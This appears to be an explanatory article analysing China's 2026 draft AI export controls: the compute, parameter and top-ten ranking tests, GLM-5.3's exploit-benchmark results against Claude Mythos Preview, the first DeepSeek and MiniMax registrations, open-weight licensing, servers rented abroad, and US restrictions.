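A sparse, mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters could have only 100 billion active ones, meaning those it uses for each token. If a developer doubles the number of experts (the groups of parameters that the model chooses from) but the model still uses the same number of experts per token, it needs almost twice as much memory to store but only slightly more computation to train on the same text. This design is attractive to Chinese companies, which have trouble getting enough advanced chips.

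On 40 trillion tokens, a model the size of Kimi K3 would reach 10^26 FLOP only if it used about 417 billion parameters for each token, or 15% of the total. With 100 billion active parameters, it would need about 167 trillion tokens. (These are illustrations, not Moonshot AI's own figures.)

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that no released Chinese model had exceeded the compute limit. If that is right, the limit would affect only future models, and companies would at first have to focus more on the other two tests. A developer could avoid the parameter test by training a model with 1.9 trillion parameters instead of 2.1 trillion, which would probably make little difference to users. But if the model ranked highly enough, it might still need a licence.

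### The changing top ten

A note in the draft's annex defines the third test as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). These evaluations could measure performance, use or efficiency, and the ministries had not said which rankings would count, according to Reuters reporting cited in EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

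The draft could restrict different models depending on the kind of ranking it uses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was in the top ten in October, according to Rong, who didn't name the ranking. A ranking by use, such as OpenRouter's, could include popular models outside the top ten for performance. A ranking by efficiency could include a small model that does simple work cheaply, even if dozens of larger models are more capable.

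A model's rank also depends on what other companies release. Suppose three American companies each put four new models at the top of a performance ranking. Those twelve models would fill the top ten, and every Chinese model would drop out without having changed. A closed Chinese model could then need a licence in October but not in December. It would need one again if the people who run the ranking counted only each company's best model.

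This is awkward for a company negotiating a long contract, but it fits one of the ministries' stated aims. The spokesperson said in answers carried by CCTV News that the ministries would remove technology from the catalogue when it was no longer advanced. The top-ten test does this automatically, whereas officials would have to revise the parameter limit. They may need to revise it fairly soon, since at least three Chinese models already exceeded the limit when the ministries proposed it.

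### GLM-5.3 and Mythos

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later, about seven weeks before the ministries proposed the draft controls. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (22 October 2026) cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the dates, although its headline suggests that the weights were published at the same time as the proposal.

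GLM-5.3 is important to the story because it came close to Mythos, the American model that had worried Chinese officials. Anthropic tested it against Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, on two measures of how well a model can exploit software flaws:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 50 (12%) | 56 (14%) |
| Separate set of 100 tasks: trials in which the model took full control of a program's execution | 4% | 6% |

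The gap of six successes on ExploitBench is small enough to be chance. Anthropic ran the tests in isolated environments, so the results don't show how often people would succeed in attacking real systems, which may have other defences.

NIST's centre for AI standards found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model it had evaluated for cyber capability, but about four months behind the leading American models. This roughly matches Anthropic's results, because Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April, four months before GLM-5.3 came out. In the summer, Z.ai's founder had predicted a Mythos-class Chinese model before the first quarter of 2027. By August, the company had nearly matched the early version of Mythos on this one skill.

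Z.ai said the model's cyber abilities had advanced faster than it expected during post-training. The draft's compute and parameter tests are poor at detecting such unexpected gains, since post-training can make a model much better at one skill without adding parameters and perhaps without adding much compute. A high place in a general ranking wouldn't necessarily reveal the skill either.

Seven weeks before the ministries proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, a Chinese company let anyone in the world download GLM-5.3, a model almost as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting software. If the ministries' main aim had been to prevent such releases, they would probably not have made the licences automatic. They may have decided that the benefits of open models were worth the risk, or they may not have known how capable GLM-5.3 was when they wrote that part of the draft.

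The successor to GLM-5.3 could be harder to ignore, because a model that writes working exploits might fall under the draft's ban on exporting malicious-code technology. EconoTimes notes that the proposal does not name GLM-5.3, but Z.ai still has more reason than most companies to ask how officials would treat a general-purpose model that can write exploits.

### The first two registrations

Late on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to CCTV, said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed interim registration, then released technology openly and licensed it for use overseas. They had done all this within six days of the requirement taking effect.

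*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions. But MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, Token Runner reported. That statement is better evidence than the post, because a listed company can face serious penalties for misleading investors. The post seems to be the only evidence for DeepSeek.

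The English reports made the registrations sound more like permission than the Chinese post did. In the translation that Stan quotes, the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and the headline described them as "cleared" to take their models abroad. ChinaTechNews called the registrations an "approval". According to the Chinese post, the companies completed the registration procedure and then carried out the releases and licensing. The October notice doesn't require them to wait for approval, so the registrations don't show that officials had examined the models and found them safe to export. They also don't show how quickly the ministry would issue licences under the final catalogue.

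It isn't clear which models the companies registered. DeepSeek would not have needed to register the published weights of V4-Pro. It may have been preparing a new model or have registered a private deal with a foreign customer. Both companies may also have registered out of caution. DeepSeek had reportedly just raised $15 billion ahead of a stock market listing, a very bad time for a dispute with the commerce ministry.

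Reuters had not named either company as attending the June and July talks. Yuyuan Tantian's post did not mention Alibaba, ByteDance or Z.ai, the three companies Reuters did name. They may have had no listed technology to export that week, or they may have registered without an announcement.

### Do automatic licences protect open releases?

How the ministry handles open models matters a lot to foreign developers. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, the largest share, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua story on Guangming Online.

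Yuyuan Tantian told companies that they could carry on their commercial work as usual under the draft. Liu Hongmei, one of the two lawyers who took part in the preparations, said licensing would not disrupt companies' overseas plans. The lawyers also said the draft reflected many of the concerns companies had raised in meetings. But they were speaking to a state-linked account, and the companies might have been less satisfied.

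Catherine Thorbecke was more worried in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). According to its summary line, Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now "but is making clear that it can". She described anxiety that Beijing might withdraw tools many people had come to depend on, and thought this could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry.

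The two views are compatible, because Yuyuan Tantian described how the rules should work at first, while Thorbecke was concerned about what officials could do later. Automatic licences would probably protect ordinary releases fairly well. The ministry has publicly promised to support open-source AI, so developers would notice if it began to delay licences for harmless models, and China's reputation for openness would suffer.

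The protection looks weaker for models that might frighten officials, because they would learn of a release in advance and could delay the licence. In a longer copy of its post, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the system would let regulators identify and cut off technology transfers that might endanger national security. It mainly meant illegal transfers and sensitive technology leaving China disguised as business cooperation, but officials could use the same procedure to stop a dangerous open-weight release.

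Foreign developers therefore don't need to worry much about losing access to the next cheap, general-purpose Chinese model. A security company that relies on Chinese models to find software flaws has more reason to worry, because officials could plausibly require an ordinary licence to export the next one, or ban its export.

### Rented servers abroad

Researchers at major Chinese AI labs wanted to know whether the rules would cover training or running models on foreign companies' servers abroad, according to a Reuters source briefed on the matter, as reported by EconoTimes. The answer could determine how useful the API exemption is.

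The controls cover deploying a model abroad but not offering API access, and companies often do the first in order to do the second. Suppose a Chinese start-up has a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants to serve customers in Indonesia. If it answers their requests from a data centre in China, no restricted technology leaves the country. If it puts a copy of the model on servers in Singapore to respond faster, the customers still get only API access, but the weights have left China.

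A company that serves foreign users from its own cloud in Singapore may get an automatic licence, but one that rents servers there from an American cloud provider might need an ordinary licence. This would favour Alibaba, which has its own data centres abroad, over a start-up that can't afford to build any. The start-up could avoid the problem by serving foreign users from China, but some of them might then refuse to send it their data.

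If the start-up trains a model from scratch on rented servers in Malaysia, the finished weights have never been in China, so they can't be exported from there. But the start-up still has to send its code and training methods to Malaysia, and the draft could restrict those. Officials could also argue that Chinese engineers exported the technology by working on it remotely, which might limit the start-up's use of the finished model more than it expected. The ministries could settle this with brief guidance.

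Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing would rather keep research and intellectual property at home and let companies earn money abroad by selling access and running services. Renting foreign servers makes that division harder to maintain. The start-up in Singapore sells only access, but its most valuable property is on another company's machines.

### American restrictions in the same month

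American restrictions also threatened Chinese companies' foreign business in October. On 21 October, China's commerce ministry protested against a US order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese companies' AI products and services, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also objected to recent US sanctions on Chinese companies for alleged theft of trade secrets.

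The order to civilian agencies covers Chinese AI companies in general, so it presumably applies to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as well as DeepSeek and MiniMax. It is less clear whether the trade-secret sanctions cover any of them, because the ministry's statement doesn't name the sanctioned companies. Z.ai was already on the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist under a separate measure from 2025.

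Because the order limits what American agencies may use and the Chinese draft limits what Chinese companies may export, a federal agency could lose access to a Chinese model that China would still allow it to download. Neither measure would normally prevent a private American company from running a published Chinese model on its own servers, though the company might avoid the model if it hoped to sell software to the government.

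The commerce ministry called the American order an overstretching of national security, the same complaint Xi had made in July. Five days earlier, the ministry had proposed its own restrictions partly on security grounds, though the Chinese draft is based on types of technology and the American order on where a company comes from. The spokesperson still urged Washington to make good use of the new dialogue on AI, so the ministry had not given up on an agreement.

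### The draft in early December

The public consultation closed on 15 November. In the notice, MOFCOM and the science ministry asked for comments on the scope of the new entries, their numerical limits, the controls and the exemptions. People could submit comments by email, fax or post, and organisations had to stamp theirs with their official seal. The ministries didn't promise to publish the comments or reply to them, so outsiders may never learn what the AI companies asked for.

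The ministries do not seem to have published a final catalogue by 5 December. Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final version on the ministry's pages on 28 October, and nothing since then suggests that the ministries have finished the catalogue. Until they finish it, interim registration remains the only new requirement.

There also seems to be no public report of the ministry delaying or refusing a model release. That isn't surprising, because the notice gives the ministry no explicit power to refuse a registration. A company could still be holding back a model while it waits for guidance, and outsiders probably couldn't tell this from an ordinary delay.
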